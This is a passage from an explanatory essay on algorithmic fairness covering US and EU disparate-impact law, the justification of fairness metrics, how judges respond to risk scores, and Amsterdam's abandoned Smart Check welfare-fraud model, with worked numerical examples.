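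The law is less clear about methods that use group membership only in training, such as reweighing. The main precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotions, and white firefighters did better on it than others. The city discarded the results, partly because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Reweighing changes the training data before anyone applies, so it looks more like designing a test than discarding its results.

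The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, arguing that even a facially neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reading, reweighing records or penalising a gap during training would be risky even if the finished model treated every applicant alike. Searching for more accurate features would be safer, even if it also narrowed the gap.

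The opinion does not settle the matter. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* points out that the Supreme Court has not overturned two rulings from 1979 and 1987 that allow some voluntary affirmative action plans in limited circumstances.

In the European Union, getting the data is often the first obstacle. EU data protection law restricts the use of information on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though sex and age are not on that list. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets companies that develop high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the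 bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

A developer could therefore use ethnicity to measure a gap and then retrain the model. The exception is poorly suited to group thresholds, because a bank would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model. The 2024 text also covers the developer but not a bank that buys the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category.

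### The same ratio under a new policy

US federal policy on disparate impact changed sharply in 2025 and 2026. An April 2025 executive order aims to end disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then stopped investigations based on disparate impact. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an EEOC commissioner objected, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools that can be biased.

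In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the Uniform Guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Each of the three steps then becomes harder for the applicants in the example:

- They have to prove that the model itself caused the disparity, and not some outside factor such as unequal schooling.
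- The employer has to show only that the model is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related.
- They have to prove that an alternative would work equally well, including on cost. If the better data were expensive, the employer could refuse them.

Other agencies have followed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations through an interim rule. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC (2026) has proposed to end the workforce reports that employers, unions and schools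 file with it, which would leave less data for measuring disparities.

The EEOC also plans to repeal the Uniform Guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the agency had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, which are evidently the same ones. The proposal does not itself repeal them, and none of these steps changes the statute. A lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private plaintiffs can still sue for disparate impact. Some states also have their own requirements.

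These changes are strong evidence for contestability. The ratio in the example is 42% under both the old policy and the new one, but its consequences depend on who brings the case and which reading of the statute the court accepts. Selbst et al. and the Office of Legal Counsel also agree, for very different reasons, that a statistical disparity alone does not establish discrimination.

### Giving reasons for a metric

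Formulas can cause the procedural problem, but they can also help with it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that human motives are hard to prove. A manager who rejects a candidate can invent a reason afterwards, or may not know the real one. With an algorithm, an investigator can check which outcome it predicts and which features it uses, and can run it again with one feature changed. In the health programme that predicted medical costs, researchers could trace the disparity to the label because somebody had written it down, whereas nobody could have examined the unstated aims of thousands of doctors.

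This advantage depends on access. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep records of their data and design choices, because a secret algorithm may be no easier to examine than a manager's decision. Even full access shows only how the model works, not why an institution adopted it.

Weerts and colleagues agree that mathematics cannot determine which metric to use, and they set out the moral and factual assumptions that could justify a choice in a particular case. They extend a framework by Hertweck and colleagues that traces whether a difference between groups arises in people's chances to develop their potential, in the measurement of their abilities, or in the model. They add the question of how much a decision benefits or harms the person it is about.

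| Source of the difference | Further assumptions | Metric this could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust circumstances kept one group from developing its potential | The groups have equal potential, and a positive decision benefits everyone | Demographic parity |
| The records understate one group's abilities | The groups' true base rates are equal | Demographic parity |
| The model predicts less well for one group | The records are accurate and base rates are equal | Equalized odds |

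Enforcing a fairness metric to remedy an injustice can hurt the victims of that injustice. Suppose 20 of 100 people in group A and 10 of 100 in group B will develop a disease, and the difference is due to group A's unjustly poor access to good food. A preventive treatment helps these 30 people but has severe side effects for anyone else. If 30 treatments are available, demographic parity requires giving 15 to each group. At least five people in group A who need the treatment then go without it, and at least five in group B suffer the side effects without benefiting.

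A justified metric can still be a bad target for an algorithm. If a disease often shows no symptoms in one group, doctors may know that they are missing cases there without knowing which people have it. Forcing equal treatment rates would then treat many people who don't have the disease. A correction works better when the distortion is uniform. Suppose supervisors rate everyone in group B ten points too low. A cut-off of 70 for everyone then requires a true performance of 80 from group B but only 70 from group A. Lowering the cut-off for group B to 60 would hold both groups to the same standard. This answers the common objection that group thresholds hold groups to different standards, but only if someone knows the size of the distortion.

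Thresholds also contain a judgement about costs. With calibrated scores, and if correct decisions cost nothing, the best threshold is

t = (cost of a false positive) / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

The bank's threshold of 0.6 implies that a bad loan is 1.5 times as costly as refusing a good borrower. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 for group B would imply that refusing a good borrower from that group is 1.5 times as costly as a bad loan. People might defend this change because of past injustice. But when an algorithm picks thresholds to equalise a rate, the implied costs change without anyone having argued that they should.

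Wielinga, in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from the good that a decision distributes. The philosopher Michael Walzer held that goods such as health care, money and political power should each be distributed by their own criterion, which depends on what the good means to a community. He considered it unjust if having one good, such as wealth, gives people more of another that should be distributed according to need. An analyst therefore asks what a system distributes, by what criterion people should receive it, and which parts of society the distributors and recipients represent.

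Wielinga's example is an algorithm that flags people on unemployment benefit for fraud inspections, and might flag those without a university education more often. Benefits should go to people who need them, so the worst mistake is to flag someone who is entitled to them. Wielinga concludes that the metric closest to this principle is equal rates of this mistake across groups, but that distributing benefits by need also requires keeping the number of mistakes small. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 honest claimants. One system wrongly flags 100 in each group, and another wrongly flags 20 in one and 30 in the other. The first has equal rates, but the second is better by Wielinga's reasoning because it wrongly flags 50 people instead of 200.

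Wielinga acknowledges that the approach has limits. Race and gender are not goods that people distribute, so the theory can condemn racial or gender discrimination but does not make it central. People in a large, diverse society may also disagree about what a good is for. Wielinga's work and that of Weerts and colleagues both make it easier to debate which metric to use, but neither offers a rule for choosing one.

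### How an argument about fairness ends

Selbst and colleagues explain why a doubtful definition can become widely accepted. They borrow from the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how new technologies take their final form. At first, different social groups see different problems for a technology to solve, and designers produce competing versions. The competition ends in "closure" when an influential group considers its problem solved, whether or not the winning version is the best.

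Closure can also be merely rhetorical, in that people may declare a problem solved or redefine it to fit a solution they already have. Selbst and colleagues worry that computer scientists will do this with fairness by treating a system as fair once it satisfies a formula. Feldman and colleagues, for instance, turned the four-fifths rule into a measure and named it "disparate impact", and the AIF360 toolkit uses the same name for the ratio of selection rates. A programmer who sees the value 0.42 under that name could easily take it as proof of unlawful discrimination, when it is only the first step in a legal argument.

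Selbst and colleagues suggest a remedy that is milder than their second claim. They say that avoiding the trap does not necessarily mean rejecting mathematical definitions, because different definitions can solve different groups' problems. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, predictive parity was relevant to a concern of the courts, and false positive rates to a concern of defendants.

This concession makes the second claim more plausible but less radical. A formula can measure something a particular group has reason to care about, even if no formula covers everything fairness means. The concession also raises the question of who chooses the formula. Selbst and colleagues note that companies selling risk scores influence that choice, while the people being scored usually have little say. They warn that researchers may become "accidental kingmakers" by working on the concerns of whichever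 groups they already know.

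## How institutions react to a tool, and when not to build one

Researchers usually test a fairness method on records from before anyone used it. Once a court or an employer adopts a tool, the people there may behave differently, and the old records cannot show how. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee these changes the "ripple effect trap".

### What changes when a score arrives

Without a risk score, a judge deciding bail listens to a probation officer's recommendation and estimates the risk. Selbst and colleagues expect that, with a score, some judges will defer to it because it looks rigorous, while others will resist it because they dislike private companies' influence over their work. Either response may change as judges get used to the scores or come under political pressure. Scores can also misrepresent risks in ways that undermine the legitimacy of both the scores and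 the officials who use them, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

The people being scored also react to the tool. COMPAS draws partly on a questionnaire, which asks, for example, how many of the defendant's friends have been arrested. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants have such friends, and 60% of those 40 reoffend, compared with 30% of the other 60. If half of the 40 learn to answer "none", 37.5% of the people who give that answer will reoffend, but the model will still score them at 30%. If only one racial group has lawyers who explain this, the scores will no longer be calibrated within groups, even though the model hasn't changed.

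A tool can also become part of an existing power struggle. Selbst and colleagues cite the sociologist Steve Barley, who studied two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians, already competing for authority, argued over who could manage the machine and interpret its results. Control of a risk score can also change hands. A county might adopt one to release more people and, after a local election, use the same scores to keep more people in jail.

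Finally, a score can change what an institution tries to achieve. Selbst and colleagues list seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score is mainly relevant to incapacitation, which means preventing crime by locking people up. A judge who sees the score in every case may give it more weight than goals that nobody has measured.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found evidence of such a shift in an experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans. In the bail task, seeing a risk assessment made participants more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, it made them more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. These shifts counteracted the benefit of more accurate predictions. The participants were not judges, so the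 experiment shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in court.

### What judges did with scores

The best-studied case is Kentucky, which has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides*. In June 2011, a new policy required judges to consider the scores and recommended against money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendations.

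The Intercept (2020) gives a larger figure from a study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. Both figures can be right, because some of these defendants would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits.

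Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same policy to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Kentucky calculated risk the same way before and after June 2011, but only low- and moderate-risk cases received the new recommendation. Lenient bail decisions in these cases rose by 50% relative to high-risk cases.

Part of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the policy made them look. To check this, Albright examined the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. Judges had apparently used the risk levels in about 80% of cases even before the policy. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk. Lenient bail also rose by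 about 15 percentage points for people with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, even though a score could hardly have given judges new information about them.

Albright's explanation is that recommendations reduce judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. Two tools can therefore produce identical scores, and so identical results on every score-based fairness metric, yet lead to different decisions because only one attaches a recommendation.

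The recommendation did not help everyone equally. In slides on the study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Judges see more than the score, so this difference does not by itself prove that they were biased, but it does mean that the same recommendation can lead to different results for the two groups. Suppose judges used to grant lenient bail to 40 of 100 moderate-risk defendants in each group, and now grant it to 65 white and 55 Black defendants. Both groups are better off, but there is now a 10-point gap between them. Whether that counts against the tool depends on whether one compares the groups with each other or each group with its own earlier rate.

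Stevenson and Doleac's later work on felony sentencing in Virginia found that judges used the risk scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that young defendants tend to score as high-risk, while judges often treat youth as grounds for leniency. The judges were overruling the score to serve a goal it did not measure, whereas Selbst and colleagues fear that the tool will crowd out such goals.

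The cleanest test is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on nine risk factors. Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomised whether the judge saw the score in each case. Seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour, and it hardly changed existing racial differences.

Results from other places also conflict. According to an opinion article in The Hill, pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after courts began to use risk assessment, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio. New Jersey reformed its bail law at the same time, so the drop cannot all be attributed to risk assessment. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, found that judges varied widely in how they used risk assessment in sentencing and were divided in their attitudes to it.

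Some of the disagreement probably arises because each place changed something different. Kentucky introduced a statewide policy with a recommended decision, while the Wisconsin trial varied only whether a judge saw an assessment. Albright also cites a study of US immigration enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed recommendations to release people, although it changed its predictions at the same time. These findings support the warning about ripple effects, but they don't support a general rule about which direction those effects take. They also weaken guarantees that depend on a fixed model of the judge, because judges' responses in Kentucky and Virginia changed over the years.

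### A model of delayed effects

Some ripple effects can be studied mathematically. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues model what happens to borrowers after a lender applies a fairness constraint. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, so a loan to someone likely to default may leave that person worse off.

Suppose repayment adds 60 points to a credit score and a default removes 80. For a borrower who repays with probability q, the expected change is

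60q − 80(1 − q) = 140q − 80.

This is positive only if q is above 0.57. In the loan example, a loan to someone in group B with a score of 0.8 therefore adds 32 points on average. A loan at a score of 0.4 costs the borrower 24 points, and a loan at 0 costs 80. The average change for all 100 people in group B depends on the bank's rule:

| Rule | Loans to group B | Repaid | Defaults | Average change in credit score |
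|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 25 | 20 | 5 | +8.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 35 | 24 | 11 | +5.6 |
| Equalized odds, with scores | 45 | 24 | 21 | −2.4 |
| Demographic parity, at group A's rate | 60 | 30 | 30 | −6.0 |

Equal opportunity improves the group's average score, but by less than the original decisions do. The other two rules lower it, which could make the next round of loans harder to get.

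A fairness constraint can also help. If the bank had been too cautious and lent to only 10 of the 25 best applicants in group B, the average gain would have been 3.2 points. A rule that led it to lend to all 25 would have raised the gain to 8. With a smaller penalty of 40 points per default, even demographic parity would raise the group's average, by 6 points. Liu and colleagues prove in general that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

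The model follows borrowers for only one round and measures only their credit scores, although a loan that ends in default may have paid for an education or cost a family its home. Still, it answers a question about ripple effects with the field's usual tools, so formal methods do not by themselves lead researchers into the trap, though researchers have to think of the effect first. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, observe that most evaluations are static and cite the work by Liu and colleagues as an example of what studying longer-term dynamics can reveal.

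### When to leave the tool unbuilt

Selbst and colleagues attribute the solutionism trap to the order in which researchers work. Researchers tend to start from a model and add social context step by step. This may improve the model, but nobody asks whether it should exist.

Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which starting from technology may be a mistake. One is when fairness is contested or changing, because a model needs a fixed definition. The other is when the setting is too complex to model. To model bail decisions, a designer would need to know how police, prosecutors and judges introduce bias into the data, how poverty affects crime, and whether missing a court date is mostly a sign of poverty. Selbst and colleagues argue that without enough information, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better.

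Taken literally, the first condition would rule out almost every tool for hiring, lending or bail, because people disagree about fairness in all three areas. It would also count against many alternatives, such as a law that presumes release for certain charges, since that law also fixes a view of fairness. But legislators debate a law in public and can repeal it, whereas a vendor can fix a view of fairness in code that few people read. That is a good reason to make a tool's value judgements visible, but a weaker reason not to build the tool.

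The second condition also seems too strong. Nobody modelled the whole US health system before changing the label in the algorithm that predicted medical costs, yet the change removed most of the bias. Researchers knew this because they could compare the scores with patients' health. Complexity is a better argument against a tool when nobody can make such a comparison.

People often object that refusing to build a tool leaves biased human decisions in place. The Law360 opinion article *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* argues that no human is an expert predictor and that carefully analysed data are far better than a judge's gut feeling. It also concedes that the real problem may be judges' deep-seated reluctance to release people. Better predictions would not remove that reluctance, though the article mentions evidence that judges are more comfortable releasing low-risk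 defendants when treatment is available.

Selbst and colleagues accept that judges' own estimates of risk can be biased. They want researchers to compare a proposed tool with other algorithms, with existing human practice, and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary, such as presuming release for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime.

Suppose a court sees 200 defendants, 150 of them charged with nonviolent crimes. It detains 45 of the 150 and 30 of the other 50. A risk score with equal error rates might reduce the number detained from 75 to 60. Releasing everyone charged with a nonviolent crime would reduce it to 30 without predicting anything. A comparison limited to algorithms would leave out this policy, though the court would still have to compare missed hearings and new crimes under each option.

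Some evidence supports policies of this kind. Green reports that several jurisdictions observed no increase in reoffending after they stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. Green also cites research in which pretrial detention prevented some crime in the short run but made defendants more likely to commit crimes later, with no net effect on crime. An institution can also decide against a tool after trying it, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model.

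### The five questions applied to bail

Selbst and colleagues suggest considering the traps in roughly the reverse of the order in which they introduce them. For a pretrial risk score, the questions run as follows:

1. **Solutionism:** Is a risk score a suitable way to reduce pretrial detention? Researchers study the local court and compare the score with current practice and other policies. They continue only if the score is still the best option or there is no way to avoid building one, for instance because the law requires it, as Pennsylvania's does for sentencing.
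2. **Ripple effect:** How will the score change the court? Predicting danger may draw attention away from rehabilitation, and judges may not follow the recommendations. A pilot study can help to find out.
3. **Formalism:** Can the system respect fair procedure and disagreement? The designers might use a model that people can interpret and give defence lawyers a formal way to challenge a score, either because the data are wrong or because of the client's circumstances.
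4. **Portability:** Do the assumptions behind the method hold in this court, especially if its designers had another use in mind, such as hiring?
5. **Framing:** Does the analysis include the people who use the score? The fairness criterion should apply to the decision to detain or release, and the data should record the same outcome that the designers want to predict.

Designers don't have to resolve every difficulty before building something, but they should report what they found on all five points as limitations of the work.

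It makes sense to ask first whether to build a tool at all, because dropping the project costs little before anyone has paid for a model. The order cannot be strict, though, because the pilot in the second step may show that judges ignore the score, which would reopen the first question. Kentucky's experience also suggests that a pilot needs to run for years. A study of a few months would have recorded the initial rise in releases without money bail and missed most of the decline.

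### Starting from the injustice

Green starts earlier than Selbst and colleagues, with the inequality that leads people to want a fairer tool. A risk score that predicted reoffending perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. With the base rates in the COMPAS data, it would still mark 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as high-risk. If judges followed it, they would detain Black defendants more often, and Green argues that this would punish Black communities for conditions that past and present discrimination created.

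Green calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" and objects that it leaves reformers with a choice between a supposedly fair tool and the status quo. The alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps:

1. Ask whether the gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If so, look for reforms outside the decision itself, such as better access to housing, or support for high-risk defendants instead of jail.
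3. Ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

Green's third step could lead to quite different software. For example, several states already use algorithms to clear criminal records faster, which probably benefits minority and low-income people most. If the answer to both parts of the first question is no, Green considers ordinary fairness methods appropriate.

The argument about the perfect predictor is persuasive because it would still hold however much the score improved. But the people who choose the tool can't make most of the reforms themselves. A county court can support defendants and detain fewer of them, but it can't build houses or fix the schools, and it still has to decide what to do with each new defendant.

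Fazelpour and Lipton use a distinction from political philosophy to examine who should do what. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and measure the actual world by its distance from it, while non-ideal theorists start from a particular injustice, look for its causes and ask who is responsible for correcting them. Fazelpour and Lipton see fairness metrics as ideal theory on a small scale, because people who use them treat a gap between groups as a distance from justice and closing the gap as progress.

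Equalising outcomes across groups can go wrong. A judge who denies parole to everyone, whatever the facts of each case, treats all groups equally but violates everyone's right to a proper hearing. In research on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science, a method had to equalise the admission rates of women and men without using gender, so it favoured applicants in subfields that many women choose.

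An invented version shows the effect:

| Subfield | Applicants | Admitted before | Admitted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–computer interaction | 60 women, 40 men | 6 women, 4 men | 12 women, 8 men |
| Machine learning | 20 women, 80 men | 6 women, 24 men | 4 women, 16 men |
| Overall admission rate | 80 women, 120 men | 15% and 23% | 20% and 20% |

The method achieves demographic parity, but it admits fewer women in machine learning, where they were already scarce. It also gives future applicants a reason to avoid that subfield. Someone who first asked why so few women were entering the programme would be unlikely to choose this remedy.

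Fazelpour and Lipton accept many metrics as diagnostic tests, but they object to treating a good result as a certificate of fairness. Doing so lets a company claim to have dealt with the problem while going on as before. They leave open what a non-ideal approach would look like in practice.

Sahlgren (2024), in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, proposes six answers:

- Explain and reduce specific cases of unfairness, without first defining a fair model.
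- Rank the options that are actually available, including the existing process.
- Treat a fairness criterion as a long-term target, and judge each step by its later effects as well.
- Take account of past injustice that shaped the data.
- Take account of what happens between a prediction and its consequences, such as a judge's decision.
- Plan for people and organisations that do not do their share.

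The second answer matches the comparison Selbst and colleagues want, and the third fits Liu and colleagues' model. Sahlgren argues that these approaches complement the usual methods rather than replace them. Researchers can study fairness in a simplified setting, just as physicists study frictionless surfaces although almost none exist, provided that nobody applies the results directly to a real court. The less idealised approaches give more practical advice, but researchers who use them may lose sight of the goal through a series of compromises.

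This seems the most useful way to settle the dispute. Someone comparing two imperfect tools still needs a standard to judge which is less unfair. The existing metrics provide several, but they do not list the options or explain the gap.

### Do these procedures improve decisions?

The most practical procedure so far comes from safety engineering. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, analysts map the steps of a process and look for points where unfairness could arise. They rate each hazard by its impact and likelihood, so a likely hazard with moderate impact counts as a medium-high risk. They then propose changes to the process.

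When the researchers tried this on recruitment, they found 15 hazards at a machinery company and 14 at a public university. Many did not involve a model. At the company, managers could appoint an internal candidate without considering outsiders, tiredness and the order of applications could affect how they read CVs, and nobody was responsible for checking that every step took place. The proposed remedy for the last was to make someone responsible for regular reviews. An audit of hiring software would have missed most of these problems.

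The method's results depend heavily on who applies it. Two analysts worked separately at first, and their lists had only 7 of the 15 hazards at the company and 6 of the 14 at the university in common. Only one analyst found each of the remaining hazards, so a third might well have found more.

Three practitioners, one from the company and two from the university, then judged the results. They found the hazards relevant and most of the proposed changes appropriate, but warned that conditions in their organisations might prevent some of these changes. This is evidence that the analysis makes sense to people who know the process. The study did not measure whether hiring became fairer, and three people are too few to show how well the method would work elsewhere.

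There is even less evidence for the other procedures. Selbst and colleagues, Green, Fazelpour and Lipton, and Sahlgren all argue from theory and examples, and none tests whether institutions that follow their advice make fairer decisions. Evidence may also be slow to arrive because few researchers use the advice. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) say in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that mainstream machine learning research rarely engages in depth with critical work of this kind, and they name the five abstraction traps as an example.

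## Amsterdam's debiased welfare model in use

Amsterdam's welfare department followed much of the advice that critics and toolkit makers give. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. It consulted welfare recipients, measured the bias of its own caseworkers, debiased the model and ran a pilot in 2023. The city abandoned the project after the pilot went badly.

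Outsiders know a lot about the case because the city disclosed its code and cooperated with an audit. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Amsterdam meant its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding errors, and expected to save €2.4 million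 a year.

The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could have served as a proxy for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) explain in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that this type of model calculates a score for each feature and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each feature contributed. But how it arrives at each score is still opaque, and Meuwese and colleagues doubt that the statistics would help an applicant contest a decision.

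The training data consisted of about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model:

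| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (selection rate) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share flagged among people who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

A flag is bad for the applicant, so non-Dutch applicants come off worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth.

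The city chose to equalise the third measure across groups. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that this burden should fall evenly on all groups. They rejected the fourth measure because they thought it was about the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. The third measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to check the people it flags. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the people it did not flag were in order.

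A drawback is that the measure depends on base rates. Dividing the third row by the second gives the share of each group that did not warrant investigation, about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. The difference would be small if few applications in either group warranted investigation, which is probably the case in everyday work.

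### The correction and the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

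The city then reweighted the training data, much as in Kamiran and Calders's method. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. On the pre-pilot data, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

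The correction covered only nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be flagged by mistake, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city had not looked at parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. The city's published totals cover one characteristic at a time, so they cannot be used to check for this.

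In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time the scores could affect the applicants. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. Investigations increased, and they were about as likely as before to find a real problem.

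Staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Meuwese and colleagues report that the city decided in early 2024 not to adopt the model, after a final evaluation. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

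### Why investigations increased

The extra investigations have a likely technical cause. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive gives scores that are too high where positives are rare. If applications that warrant investigation look the same in both settings, and so do those that don't, the correction is

real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds in real applications / odds in the training data).

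A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If half the training cases but only 7% of real applications warrant investigation, the real odds are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with a real chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

This calculation is rough, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and the true share may differ. But it agrees with the pilot results, in which Lighthouse Reports found far more false positives relative to false negatives than before. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold, which would have been easy to raise, was too low.

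### Why the bias reversed

The reversal is harder to explain. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher whose group the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations would reproduce old biases. That may be true, but the first model did not simply copy the caseworkers, because its bias was the opposite of theirs.

The way caseworkers chose whom to investigate could have turned a bias against Dutch applicants into a model bias against non-Dutch ones. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 60 in each warrant investigation. Caseworkers refer all of these for investigation, along with 40 other non-Dutch applicants and 68 other Dutch ones. Of the people investigated, 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch then warrant it, although the rate among all applicants is the same for both groups. A model trained only on investigated cases would learn that non-Dutch applicants are riskier,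 because caseworkers had needlessly investigated more Dutch ones. These percentages match the base rates implied by the first model's results. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, and it would explain only the first model's bias.

One possible reason for the second is that the applicants changed. The pre-pilot applications dated from April 2021 to March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. As Schrouff and colleagues showed for hospital patients, a correction that narrows a gap in one population can widen it in another. Testing this explanation would require the individual records.

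The low threshold may have contributed too. A threshold can determine which group is wrongly flagged more often, though Lighthouse Reports treats the low threshold as a separate problem from the bias. Suppose that among 1,000 Dutch applicants who need no investigation, 250 score between 0.56 and 0.8 and 20 score higher, while among 1,000 such non-Dutch applicants, 180 score in that range and 40 score higher. A threshold of 0.56 would wrongly flag 270 Dutch and 220 non-Dutch applicants, but a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly flag 20 Dutch and 40 non-Dutch applicants.

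Different labeling is another possible explanation. A false positive here is a flagged application that a staff member judged not worth investigating. If the experts in the pre-pilot and the staff in the pilot applied different standards, the measured bias could change even if the model behaved the same way.

Chance may also have contributed, so a ratio reported without the counts is weak evidence. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the difference would still be about 22%, but chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

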